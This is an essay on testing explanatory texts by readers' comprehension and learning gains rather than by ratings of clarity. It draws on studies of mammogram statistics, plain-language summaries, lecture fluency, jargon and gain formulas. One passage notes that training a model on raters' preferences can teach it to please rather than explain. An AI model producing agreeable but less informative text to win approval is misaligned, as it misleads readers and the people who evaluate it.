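# Reader comprehension and learning gains as tests of explanatory writing

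## How readers' performance could verify an explanation

Explanatory writing, such as textbooks, manuals, patient leaflets and popular science articles, is meant to help readers understand or do something they could not before. Usually an editor, a reviewer or a panel of raters reads it and judges whether it is clear. The alternative is to test what readers can answer or do after reading it. Education researchers have long tested learners before and after teaching, and language model researchers have begun to use the same procedure to evaluate machine-written explanations.

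A standard problem from research on statistical reasoning shows why opinion may not be enough to judge an explanation. Suppose a leaflet must explain what a positive screening mammogram means. One version, reproduced in *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, gives probabilities. A woman in routine screening has a 1% chance of breast cancer. If she has it, the probability that she tests positive is 80%; if she does not, it is 9.6%. Another version, from *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, gives counts. Of 10,000 women in screening, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. An editor could defend the probabilities as more concise or the counts as more concrete, but has no rule of style for choosing between them.

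Both versions lead to the same answer. With probabilities, the reader needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), or about 7.8%. With counts, the reader divides 80 by 80 + 950. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students who worked on four problems of this type answered correctly 7% of the time from probabilities and 45% of the time from counts. On one of the four problems, the figures were 1% and 59%. However, part of the arithmetic is already done in the counts, so they may make the calculation easier without making the idea clearer.

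### Verifiers and raters

An outcome verifier is a procedure that judges a piece of work by a measured result rather than by anyone's opinion of it. For computer code, a programmer writes and runs tests, each pairing an input with the output that the program must produce. For a formal proof, a proof-checking program can confirm that every line follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. In both cases, somebody has specified beforehand what counts as success. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei's essay on which tasks AI systems can learn, describes answer keys and test cases as work done in advance that makes each later check quick.

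Verifiers matter to AI developers because they supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. When a verifier can do the scoring, developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and the score is often 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that such scores capture only a narrow part of quality, so subjective tasks still need human feedback.

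A judge's opinion can be a poor substitute for a real check. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) selected training problems for a small coding model by running trial solutions against tests. Training on these problems raised the model's average on three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a language model assessed the trial solutions instead, the average reached only 25.0, even though that judge could compare each solution with the correct one.

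Developers have no test suite for prose, so they rely on human or machine raters. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) gives the lack of verifiable rewards as one reason models' writing had lagged behind their mathematics and code. The leading models it tested as judges barely beat chance at picking the better of two passages, and one preferred a model's paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement on short stories from a Reddit forum, where the best judge not trained for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched readers' upvotes in 73% of pairs. Newer judges may do better, but even a perfect score on either benchmark would only show that a model had reproduced people's preferences.

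Researchers often judge explanations, like stories, by readers' opinions. Opinion may be all there is to measure for a story, but an explanation has a purpose beyond pleasing its reader. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why the sky is blue, and had GPT-4 answer them for readers with elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters in the role of educator placed about half of a sample of these answers at the intended level, against 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from the web. Other participants, in the role of learner, rated whether an explanation gave them new information and connected with what they already knew. Both questions are sensible, but a reader can answer yes to both about an explanation of the blue sky and still be unable to work out why sunsets are red.

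Raters' opinions become a weaker test of explanations as models come to write as well as their raters, or better. A rater can mark down an explanation for a missing step or a misleading analogy only after noticing it. If the model knows more than the rater, two drafts may differ in ways the rater cannot see, and the rater will prefer the one that reads more agreeably. Training on such ratings then teaches the model to please. In a reader test, people only have to learn from the text, not judge it. A patient with no opinion on which mammogram leaflet is better can still work out the correct answer, 7.8%, or fail to. The test does require someone to know the correct answer, and for some texts at the edge of knowledge nobody does.

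Reader tests are still much harder to train on than unit tests. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: agreement on what counts as a good solution, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise and a graded score. A quiz with a fixed answer key provides a graded score and some of the agreement. But it is slow and noisy, and each text needs new readers, because someone who has learned the material from one text already knows it when they read a rival text.

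### From text to verdict

The full procedure is to have a sample of readers read a text, test them, score their answers, compare the result with that for a rival text, and reach a verdict. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) carried out all these steps for science news in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*. For each of 30 research topics, they found three texts: the paper's abstract, a professional news article, and a post or thread on X. Thirty undergraduates in science and engineering subjects answered six questions on a topic, read one of the texts, and answered the same questions again without looking back at it.

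The procedure assumes that the texts differ in little besides the quality of the explanation, but these texts differed a good deal in other ways. Participants spent an average of 168 seconds on a news article, 92 on an abstract and 36 on a post. An advantage for news over posts may therefore reflect more content and more study time as much as better writing. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know which explanation is better, though hardly at all to someone choosing between formats.

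The sample of readers must represent the writer's intended audience. Soós and colleagues acknowledge that their participants do not represent the general public. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave both wordings of the mammogram problem to 342 college students. The students again did better with counts than with probabilities, but the benefit went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. A researcher who had recruited only less numerate readers might have concluded that the wording made little difference.

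The test that follows rests on the assumption that its questions sample the understanding the text was supposed to produce. In the science-news study, each set of six questions contained two true/false questions, two multiple-choice questions on stated facts and two that called for inference. The researchers describe their measure as comprehension of a fixed set of questions, "not scientific understanding in general", and the same description applies to any quiz.

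A score reflects understanding only if correct answers come from what the reader has understood and the chosen number summarises them fairly. Guessing, prior knowledge and lenient marking can all make it misleading. Soós and colleagues offered an "I do not know" option to reduce guessing and tested readers beforehand to allow for prior knowledge. In a later experiment comparing articles from two automatic generators, their result still depended on how they calculated the gain. Measured as the plain difference between scores before and after reading, gains did not differ significantly between the generators (p = 0.695, where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference). When the researchers scaled each gain by the room left for improvement, one generator's articles produced significantly larger gains (p = 0.048).

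A comparison assumes that the two sets of readers would have scored alike on the same text, and that the competing text sets a meaningful standard. The first experiment addressed differences between readers by rotating the formats. Each of three groups of ten students read news on one block of topics, abstracts on another and posts on the third, so that every block appeared in every format. However, a social-media post is an easy standard for a news article to beat.

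Finally, the verdict assumes that the gap is too large to be due to chance. Participants averaged 80.3% after reading news, 75.2% after abstracts and 48.6% after posts. News and abstracts both produced significantly larger gains than posts. The difference between news and abstracts was not significant, so the experiment does not show which of the two is better, despite the higher average for news. Strong support for one assumption does not make up for weak support for another. Testing ten thousand readers would make the averages more precise, but it would not fix a badly chosen question.

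### What a reader can show

Readers' performance includes comprehension, learning gain and retention, which a researcher can measure separately. Comprehension is what a reader can answer about a text's content just after reading it, such as how many of the 9,900 women without cancer test positive. Learning gain is the score after reading minus the score before, on the same or matched questions. In the science-news study, people who read abstracts went from 21.2% to 75.2%, a gain of 54 percentage points. Retention is what a reader can still answer or do after a delay of days or longer, so a researcher would ask the same woman the mammogram question again a month later.

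Transfer is success on new problems. In near transfer, the new problem closely resembles the one in the text, such as a screening test for another disease with different numbers. In far transfer, the structure or setting differs, as when a juror who has read about mammograms has to interpret a DNA match. Task success means doing what the text was meant to help the reader do. For example, a physician who has read the leaflet succeeds by correctly telling a patient what her result means.

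A good result on one test of readers does not guarantee a good result on another. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. After they learned to convert probabilities into counts, 87% could. The gain is large, though it came from a training course and not a text. Researchers would have to test the doctors later to know whether they kept the skill, and watch them at work to know whether they used it with patients.

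These measures rest on a distinction that the psychologist Walter Kintsch drew between two levels of understanding. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson call the meaning that a text expresses its textbase: the individual statements, their connections and the overall topics. A reader who has formed only a textbase can repeat the content and perhaps summarise it. Deeper understanding requires a situation model, a mental model of what the text describes, which the reader builds by combining the text with prior knowledge. In their simplest example, a turtle is on a log and a fish swims under the log. Most readers know at once that the turtle is above the fish, though no sentence contains that fact.

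Kintsch and Rawson's longer example is a school text on the heart. Two sentences explain that blood flows from the atria down to the ventricles through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase could recite the passage or say that it was about valves. To infer how the heart works, the reader must also recall that the heart has two halves, each with an atrium above a ventricle, and place the valves in that layout. They do not claim that the mind stores the two levels separately.

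Test writers need this distinction to choose their questions. A reader can answer "What are the openings called?" from the textbase alone, but needs the situation model to answer "What happens to the blood if a valve fails to close?" One reader of the mammogram leaflet may remember the numbers 80 and 950 perfectly. Another pictures 1,030 women with positive results, most of them healthy, and can work out that if the disease were ten times as common, the chance of cancer after a positive test would rise to about 48%. Both readers would get full marks on a quiz about the stated numbers. Because questions differ in how much they test memory or understanding, Kintsch and Rawson recommend using several measures together.

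### Three claims that a verdict might support

The most modest claim is that one text explains something better than another. When 59% of medical students solve a problem stated in counts and 1% solve it stated in probabilities, that is strong evidence that counts work better for similar readers on that question. The better text may still be a poor explanation.

A writer or a developer usually wants to know whether one way of writing is generally better than another. Showing this takes many pairs of texts, on different subjects and preferably by different authors. Any one pair differs in accidental ways, and testing more readers on it doesn't remove those differences. The case for counts over probabilities has support from many studies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 of them and found about 24% correct answers with counts, compared with 4% with probabilities. The general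 advantage seems real but smaller than the most dramatic single experiment would suggest. Krauss and his co-authors point out that about three quarters of the participants in those studies failed even with counts.

A third claim is that what the text states is true, and readers' scores may have no bearing on it. If a misprint in the leaflet turned 950 false positives into 95, readers would divide 80 by 175 and conclude that a positive result means a 46% chance of cancer. If the examiner had taken the answer key from the leaflet, these readers would get full marks, and the misprinted leaflet would look as good as the correct one. The science-news study has the same problem, because its questions and answers came from the papers' abstracts. A news article that faithfully conveyed a mistaken finding would have scored well. Only an answer key with a source independent of the text can expose such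 an error. A physical result can sometimes serve as the key. If people follow assembly instructions and the shelf holds, the instructions were right at least about the steps that keep it up.

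## How ratings of clarity compare with measured learning

Asking people whether a text is clear is far easier than testing what they learned from it, since ratings need no answer key and the same person can judge both of the texts being compared. Ratings could replace tests if people usually learned more from the text rated clearer. Several groups of researchers have checked whether this is so by collecting ratings and test scores from the same people.

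### Plain-language summaries, rated and tested

Many medical publishers ask for a plain-language summary, a short account of a study for readers without medical training. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt each time. One prompt specified no particular quality, four each specified one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last specified all four.

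The readers were 150 crowd workers in the United States with no medical training or graduate courses in biology. They read one of seven versions of a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions, which were the same for every version, on the study's motivation, methods and main results. They then rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. Next the summary disappeared from the screen, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally they saw it again beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was, and whether it supplied the background they needed.

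The ratings differed little between versions. No GPT-4 summary scored significantly higher than the human one on any of the five qualities, and only the version prompted for informativeness scored significantly lower, on background. Yet readers answered significantly more questions correctly from the human summaries, which were also the shortest.

The human advantage is less secure than the headline result suggests. It appeared in the multiple-choice questions, which readers answered while the summary was still visible, but not in free recall, where some GPT-4 versions did slightly, though not significantly, better. The recall score counted words shared with the summary, so it mostly rewarded memory for the wording. Another model, Llama-3, wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them, but they do not say in their description of the method whether it worked from the abstracts or the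 human summaries. If it used the summaries, only the human versions were certain to contain the answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about how well current models write, but better evidence that two measures of the same texts can disagree.

Higher ratings did go with slightly higher quiz scores. In the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, a rating higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean) on any of the five qualities went with a quiz score 0.037 to 0.048 higher, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. On a three-question quiz, that is at most about a seventh of a question. Simplicity, the quality closest to what people mean by clarity, had the smallest coefficient, though the five are too close to rank with confidence. The link between ratings and scores may have little to do with the texts. The analysis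 allowed for stable differences between participants, but someone who reads one summary more carefully than another may well score higher on it and also rate it higher.

### Feeling that one has learned

The ratings in the summary study did not reflect a measured difference, but in physics classes at Harvard, students gave higher ratings to the teaching from which they learned less. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided 149 students in two introductory courses into groups for two class meetings. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group listened while an experienced lecturer explained the material and solved sample problems as fluently as possible. The other group tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor gave the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class,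 on fluids.

After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The test's author worked from a list of learning objectives and had no access to the slides or handouts, and the instructors did not see the tests, so it was hard for either instructor to favour the tested answers.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about 68% of the students in the lecture, while reporting less learning than about 71% of them. A department that chose its teaching methods by these ratings would have chosen the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

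Students outside that experiment have reported the same feeling. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* describes a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The comparison doesn't include test scores, so the students may have been right about how much they learned.

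The Harvard students all received the same slides, handouts and worked solutions, but some had to work harder than others, so the experiment tests people's judgment of their own learning more directly than their judgment of an explanation. Shana Carpenter and her co-authors tested judgment of an explanation more directly in 2013 by keeping the content fixed and changing only the delivery. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor explained a scientific concept. She stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently in one video, and slumped over her notes and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, but they did no better on the test.

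In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter compared two recordings of a 22-minute lecture that students watched on their own computers. The recordings had the same script and slides, but in one the lecturer paused awkwardly, often said "um" and stumbled over some words. Witherby and Carpenter thought that unsupervised students might stop paying attention to the halting lecturer and so learn less. The 112 students in the first experiment rated the fluent lecture higher, both for how much they had learned and for the instructor's effectiveness, but scores on a 20-question test did not differ between the two versions. Witherby and Carpenter list several earlier replications of this result and one exception.

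Some caution is needed in applying these results to prose. A hesitant speaker still delivers every word of the script, but a clumsy writer changes the words themselves and can leave a sentence ambiguous, so awkward prose may harm comprehension more than awkward speech does. Smooth prose seems at least as likely as a smooth lecture to make people think they learned more than they did.

### How well readers judge their own comprehension

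Psychologists have studied how well readers judge their own comprehension for several decades, under the name metacomprehension. In the standard experiment, each participant reads several texts, predicts how well they will do on a test of each, and then takes the tests. The researcher then correlates each person's predictions with their scores. A correlation of +1 means the predictions tracked the scores perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated to the scores. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020), a meta-analysis of this research, found an average correlation of only +0.24 for readers without special support.

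Gamma, a common form of the correlation, is based on every pair of texts that a person read, excluding ties. If C is the number of pairs the reader put in the right order and D the number in the wrong order, gamma is (C − D) / (C + D). A gamma of 0.24 means that the reader correctly identified the better-understood text in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The 62% is only a rough equivalent because some of the studies used a different correlation. The texts in such experiments also usually cover different topics, and two explanations of the same topic may be harder to tell apart.

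Averaging many readers' answers can make up for weak individual judgment if their errors are unrelated. If each of 101 readers independently had a 62% chance of picking the better text, the majority would pick it about 99 times in 100. But the students who watched the fluent lecturer erred in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

### Why easy reading can feel like understanding

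The usual explanation for the shared error is that people judge their learning by fluency, the ease with which they take something in. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues write in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors* that students' judgments are "often misled by perceptions of fluency". Readers cannot directly inspect the mental model they have formed from a text, but they can notice whether the reading went smoothly. Fluency is often a sensible cue, since a text that nobody can follow teaches little.

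Ratings of clarity mislead in two situations. A text may feel easy for reasons other than understanding, such as familiar words or a confident tone. Or the difficulty may be part of learning, as it was for Harvard students who took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly. A mammogram leaflet that states that most positive results are false alarms is easy to read. One that asks the reader to divide 80 by 1,030 takes more work, and she may rate it lower, though she is probably better prepared to do the same calculation for another disease.

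Jargon can raise an explanation's rating while making it harder to follow. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some of the explanations were circular and only restated what they were supposed to explain. One explained the sparks that some candy gives off with "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves, and a third replaced the plain wording with those terms.

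Adding jargon to circular explanations raised readers' satisfaction by 0.68 points on the rating scale. Replacing their plain words with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.40 points but lowered rated comprehensibility by 0.48. Adding jargon had no significant effect on satisfaction with complete explanations, such as one describing how crushing sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy re-emits as light. It also made complete explanations seem less comprehensible, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered both ratings.

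Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers assume technical terms fill the gap in a circular explanation. Readers could tell that something was missing when the explanation had no jargon, but they reported fewer gaps and were more satisfied when jargon was added. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning from what the terms meant. Fluency does not explain the result, since readers were more satisfied with the explanation they found harder to understand. They appear to have assumed that the text contained an explanation somebody else could follow.

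The results are ratings, so they do not establish that readers of the jargon learned less. But they do show that the question matters, because raters scored one circular explanation higher when asked how satisfying it was and the other higher when asked how comprehensible it was. If a survey asks only about overall quality, each rater has to decide which of these that means.

It might be better to ask readers what they could do after reading. *Metacognitive accuracy and metacognition* cites evidence that readers' judgments of whether they could explain a text predict their performance better than information about the text's quality does. But in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon also inflated readers' estimates of how well they could explain the phenomenon, and they lowered those estimates after trying. Writing their own explanation also cut jargon's advantage in satisfaction by 0.55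 points, or about half. Attempting a follow-up question had a similar effect. Ratings collected after such an attempt should be more trustworthy, but collecting them takes most of the work of giving a test.

Conversation can also increase confidence and knowledge in different ways. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which people discussed socio-political issues with a language model. Richer explanations supported users' confidence partly by prompting reflection, but affected their knowledge only through how much they engaged with the material. The analysis was observational, so other differences between users may explain some of these results.

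### Formulas and expert reviewers

Readability formulas leave the reader's impression out altogether. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the American school grade a text suits:

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores at about grade 8. The formula doesn't take meaning into account. If a writer swapped "atria" and "ventricles" throughout a passage on the heart, the score would stay the same, even though the passage would now describe blood flowing in the wrong direction.

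In Guo and colleagues' data, three such formulas rated all of the GPT-4 versions as significantly easier than the human summaries, even though readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The formulas also did not rate the technical abstracts as significantly harder than the human summaries written to replace them for lay readers. The researchers tried ten other automatic measures, several of which count words shared with a reference text. Only one, QAEval, significantly predicted quiz scores in the stricter set of responses. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary. In the full set of 1,346 responses, five of the ten measures significantly predicted quiz scores, all with small effects.

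Language models match people's judgments of readability better than formulas do. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared both with difficulty labels on five collections of texts. The correlations for one formula, the SMOG index, ranged from 0.14 on summaries of scientific papers to 0.59 on human-written answers to "why" questions. A model judge reached 0.73 on the same answers and ranked well above the formulas overall. But the labels recorded how difficult people thought a text was, or what level it was meant for, not what anyone learned from it. People mentioned vocabulary most often when explaining their labels. A judge that reproduced the labels perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them. Model judges' scores have correlated only weakly with measured learning, both in the science-news study by Soós and colleagues and in another study called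 SLATE.

Expert reviewers can misjudge where readers will have trouble, even though they know the subject and have often seen what confuses beginners. In 1997, Leo Lentz and Menno de Jong compared experts' predictions with the problems readers had, and found that the experts predicted poorly. Knowing the subject may make such problems harder to notice. A cardiologist who reads that blood flows down through the valves already knows that each atrium sits above a ventricle, and can easily fail to notice that the text omits this. Experts are still useful for a different job, catching false statements that a novice would accept.

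### Where ratings agree with scores, and what they add

Ratings and scores sometimes rise together. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran an experiment similar to the Harvard one, with an adapted version of its survey, on 146 second-year medical students. The students attended sessions on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms, one as a lecture and the other with team discussion of the same cases. After the interactive session, they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test, and this time their feeling of learning also rose, by 0.56.

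The results may differ from Harvard's because the session took less effort and the medical students were used to working in teams, which they had done during their first year. They discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. Still, the two measures agreed only on average. Among students with above-median grades, the interactive session raised scores by just 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant, but raised the feeling of learning by 0.48.

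Teaching that demands less effort can also produce both higher ratings and more learning. In *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics*, students rated their satisfaction with a partly lecture-based course at 9.4 out of 10 and with a fully active one at 8.0. The partly lecture-based group also improved more on both an immediate test and a later one. Google's randomised trial of simplified texts found gains in both rated ease and accuracy. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) found that a more active workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations or more satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence, but it again suggests that one kind of opinion can track learning while another does not.

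Ratings are probably most reliable when the worse text has a fault that readers can notice, such as an undefined term or a misplaced paragraph. An editor can use ratings to discard bad drafts, but they are much less useful for choosing between two polished drafts, which is the choice a developer training a good writing model faces most often.

Opinions also cover things that a quiz leaves out. Readers in the summary study who compared a summary with its abstract could object to a distortion that none of the three questions touched. Interest matters too, and Witherby and Carpenter cite earlier findings that halting lecturers reduce students' interest and motivation even where test scores hold up. Participants in an experiment generally stay to the end, but a patient at home who finds a leaflet cold or condescending may stop before the page on what to do next, even if paid volunteers scored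 well on it.

Readers' comments also help with revision. If half the readers cannot work out what happens when a heart valve fails to close, the writer knows that the passage has failed, but not which sentence to change. If one reader complains that nobody told her what an atrium was, the writer can start by defining the term.

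## Quizzes, delayed recall, new problems and practical tasks as measures

The choice of comprehension test can determine which text scores better. In Guo and colleagues' study of medical summaries, readers of the human-written versions did better on multiple-choice questions but not on free recall. Both results can be right, because choosing an answer from a list takes a different kind of knowledge from writing one without prompts.

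### True/false and multiple-choice questions

Questions with fixed options are the easiest to score, because two people marking the same paper with an answer key will agree. These questions measure whether a reader can recognise a correct statement next to incorrect ones, but not whether she could have produced it herself. Someone who could not work out the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram might still pick 7.8% if the other options were 0%, 50% and 100%.

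The wrong options therefore matter a great deal. The Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics for physics students, has five options per question, with the wrong ones drawn from interviews. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) notes that blind guessing would give a score of 20%, but that students with consistently mistaken ideas about motion may score lower because the wrong options attract them. A mammogram question written this way would include 80% as an option, since people give that answer when they confuse the chance of testing positive with the chance of having cancer.

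Researchers can make a rough correction for guessing. If a reader knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, her expected score p is

p = k + (1 − k) / m

and rearranging gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A score of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers on a true/false test, but 50% on a test with five options.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google trial in which 4,563 participants read original texts, versions simplified by the company's Gemini model, or both, and answered two five-option questions on each text. Readers answered 44.3% of questions correctly from the originals and 48.2% from the simplified versions. Correcting for blind guessing lowers these scores to about 30% and 35%, and widens the gap from 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points.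 But readers seldom guess blindly. Some can rule out two options and choose among the other three, and others choose a wrong answer that they believe is right.

An "I do not know" option gives readers an alternative to guessing. Soós and colleagues scored it as wrong in their science-news study but recorded it separately, so they could tell whether an article had filled a gap in a reader's knowledge or corrected a mistaken belief. But people differ in how willing they are to guess, and a text that makes readers more confident without teaching them anything could raise their scores. On a true/false question, a reader who switches from "I do not know" to a blind guess gains half a point on average.

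People can sometimes answer a question about a text without reading it, by using general knowledge or clues in the answer options. In 1990, Stuart Katz and his co-authors gave students reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, without the passages, and the students still scored well above chance. In a comparison of two texts, such questions raise both groups' scores and can hide a difference between the texts. Researchers can try the questions on people who have read neither text and replace the ones those people can answer.

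The researcher must also decide whether readers may look back at the text. In the Google trial, accuracy fell by up to about nine points when they could not, but the advantage of the simplified texts stayed at about four points. In an earlier pilot, Guidroz and colleagues found that leaving long texts in view could turn a comprehension test into a search for information. That would be a fault in a test of a textbook chapter, but readers of a medicine leaflet also need to be able to find the right line.

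### Cloze tests and free recall

In a cloze test, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, readers fill in words deleted from a text, often every fifth word. Usually only the exact original word earns a point. The test is easy to make because nobody has to write questions, and it measures how well a reader can predict the missing words from the surrounding text.

Readers do much of that predicting within a single sentence. A reader who sees "blood flows from the atria down ___ the ventricles" can supply "to" from grammar alone. In 1982, Timothy Shanahan, Michael Kamil and Aileen Tobin reported that readers did about as well on cloze tests when the sentences of a passage were in random order. This is a serious weakness in a test of explanations, which depend heavily on the links between their sentences. Comparing two texts is also a problem because each text produces its own test, and the one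 with more stock phrases has gaps that are easier to fill.

In free recall, readers write down everything they remember, and scoring takes some judgment. Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006) used two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, each divided into 30 idea units, or about one for every nine words. Students earned a point for each idea they recalled, so a good paraphrase got credit, unlike with the count of shared words in Guo and colleagues' study. Two raters scored 40 of the tests, and because their scores correlated at 0.95, a single rater marked the rest.

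Guessing adds very little to free recall scores, and readers may reveal misunderstandings that no test writer would have thought to offer as an option. But every idea unit counts the same, so a reader of the heart passage who remembers a dozen details would outscore one who remembers only that the valves open in one direction and why that matters.

Recall scores are also hard to compare across texts. If one leaflet contains 30 ideas and another contains 50, readers may recall a larger share of the shorter leaflet but more ideas from the longer one. The researcher can avoid this by listing the important ideas before seeing either text, but the scores will then leave out anything else that readers learned.

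Written answers also require effort that some participants won't make. In another pilot for the Google trial, many free-text answers were too short to show what people had understood. Guidroz and colleagues suspected that participants on survey platforms had an incentive to finish quickly, and used multiple-choice questions in the main study. Roediger and Karpicke's students, by contrast, sat in groups of four or fewer with an experimenter and had seven or ten minutes to write.

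### Inference questions and new problems

An inference question has an answer that the text implies but does not state, so it tests the reader's mental model of the subject as well as memory. In the science-news study, the answer to such a question had to follow from one or more statements in the source without outside knowledge.

Whether a question calls for inference depends on the text as well as the question. "What happens if a heart valve fails to close?" requires reasoning from a reader whose text only described how valves work, but a reader whose text had a paragraph on leaking valves can answer it from memory. If the second reader does better, her text may have given her a better understanding, or it may just have contained the answer. A researcher comparing two texts therefore has to check whether either one states the answer to each question.

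Transfer problems, such as a question about screening for a different disease, reduce the risk that a reader is repeating an answer from the text. The marker can score only the final answer or give partial credit for steps, such as identifying everyone who tests positive before dividing. Partial credit distinguishes readers who made an arithmetic slip from those who did not know which numbers to divide. But a reader can solve near-transfer problems, which closely resemble the example in the text, by applying a memorised procedure without knowing why it works.

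Far transfer is better evidence of understanding, but failure is hard to interpret. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution has the same structure, since weak rays can converge on the tumour from several directions. Most readers didn't apply the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, and then most found the solution.

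A juror who fails to apply the mammogram lesson to a DNA match may therefore have understood the lesson but not recognised that it was relevant. A tester can distinguish this from a failure to understand by posing the problem first without a hint and then with one. If the text helps readers only after the hint, it has taught them something, but perhaps not in a form they would use on their own.

### Raw and normalised gain

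Researchers who give a pretest can calculate readers' learning gain with either of two common formulas:

raw gain = post − pre

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Normalised gain is the share of the available improvement that readers achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hake used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses, which had 6,542 students in total. He calculated it from each class's average scores. Courses that relied mainly on lectures averaged 0.23, and those with more active teaching averaged 0.48.

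He preferred normalised gain because the classes started from very different levels. Raw gain correlated at −0.49 with pretest scores, so classes that knew more at the start tended to gain less. The correlation for normalised gain was +0.02.

The two formulas can rank texts differently. Suppose scores rise from 40% to 85% among readers of leaflet A, and from 60% to 92% among readers of leaflet B. Leaflet A has the larger raw gain, 0.45 against 0.32. But leaflet B has the larger normalised gain, because its readers achieved 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80 of the possible improvement, while A's readers achieved 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

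Neither calculation settles which leaflet is better, because each rests on an assumption. Using raw gain means assuming that going from 40% to 50% is as great an achievement as going from 80% to 90%. Using normalised gain means assuming that an equally good text would close the same share of the gap for beginners as for readers who already know most of the material. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) give a reason to doubt the second assumption in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*. Using data from 89 courses at 17 US institutions, they compared normalised gain with the effect size d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores, and concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high pretest scores. Hake's near-zero correlation came from results that instructors had volunteered, and he warned that such a sample would favour outstanding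 courses. Leaflet B's readers started higher, so its narrow win on normalised gain may be partly an artefact of the formula.

The two formulas rank the leaflets differently only because the groups started at different levels. If both groups had started at 50%, the leaflet whose readers had the higher final average would have ranked first under both formulas. With enough readers, random assignment makes the starting levels similar, so the choice of formula matters much less.

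Normalised gain also depends on whether the researcher calculates it for the group or for each reader. Suppose one reader goes from 0 to 3 correct answers on a six-question quiz and another slips from 5 to 4. Their average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, a normalised gain of about 0.29. Calculated separately, the readers' gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. A single mistake by someone who started near the top can therefore make a text look harmful. The formula divides by zero for a reader who starts with full marks.

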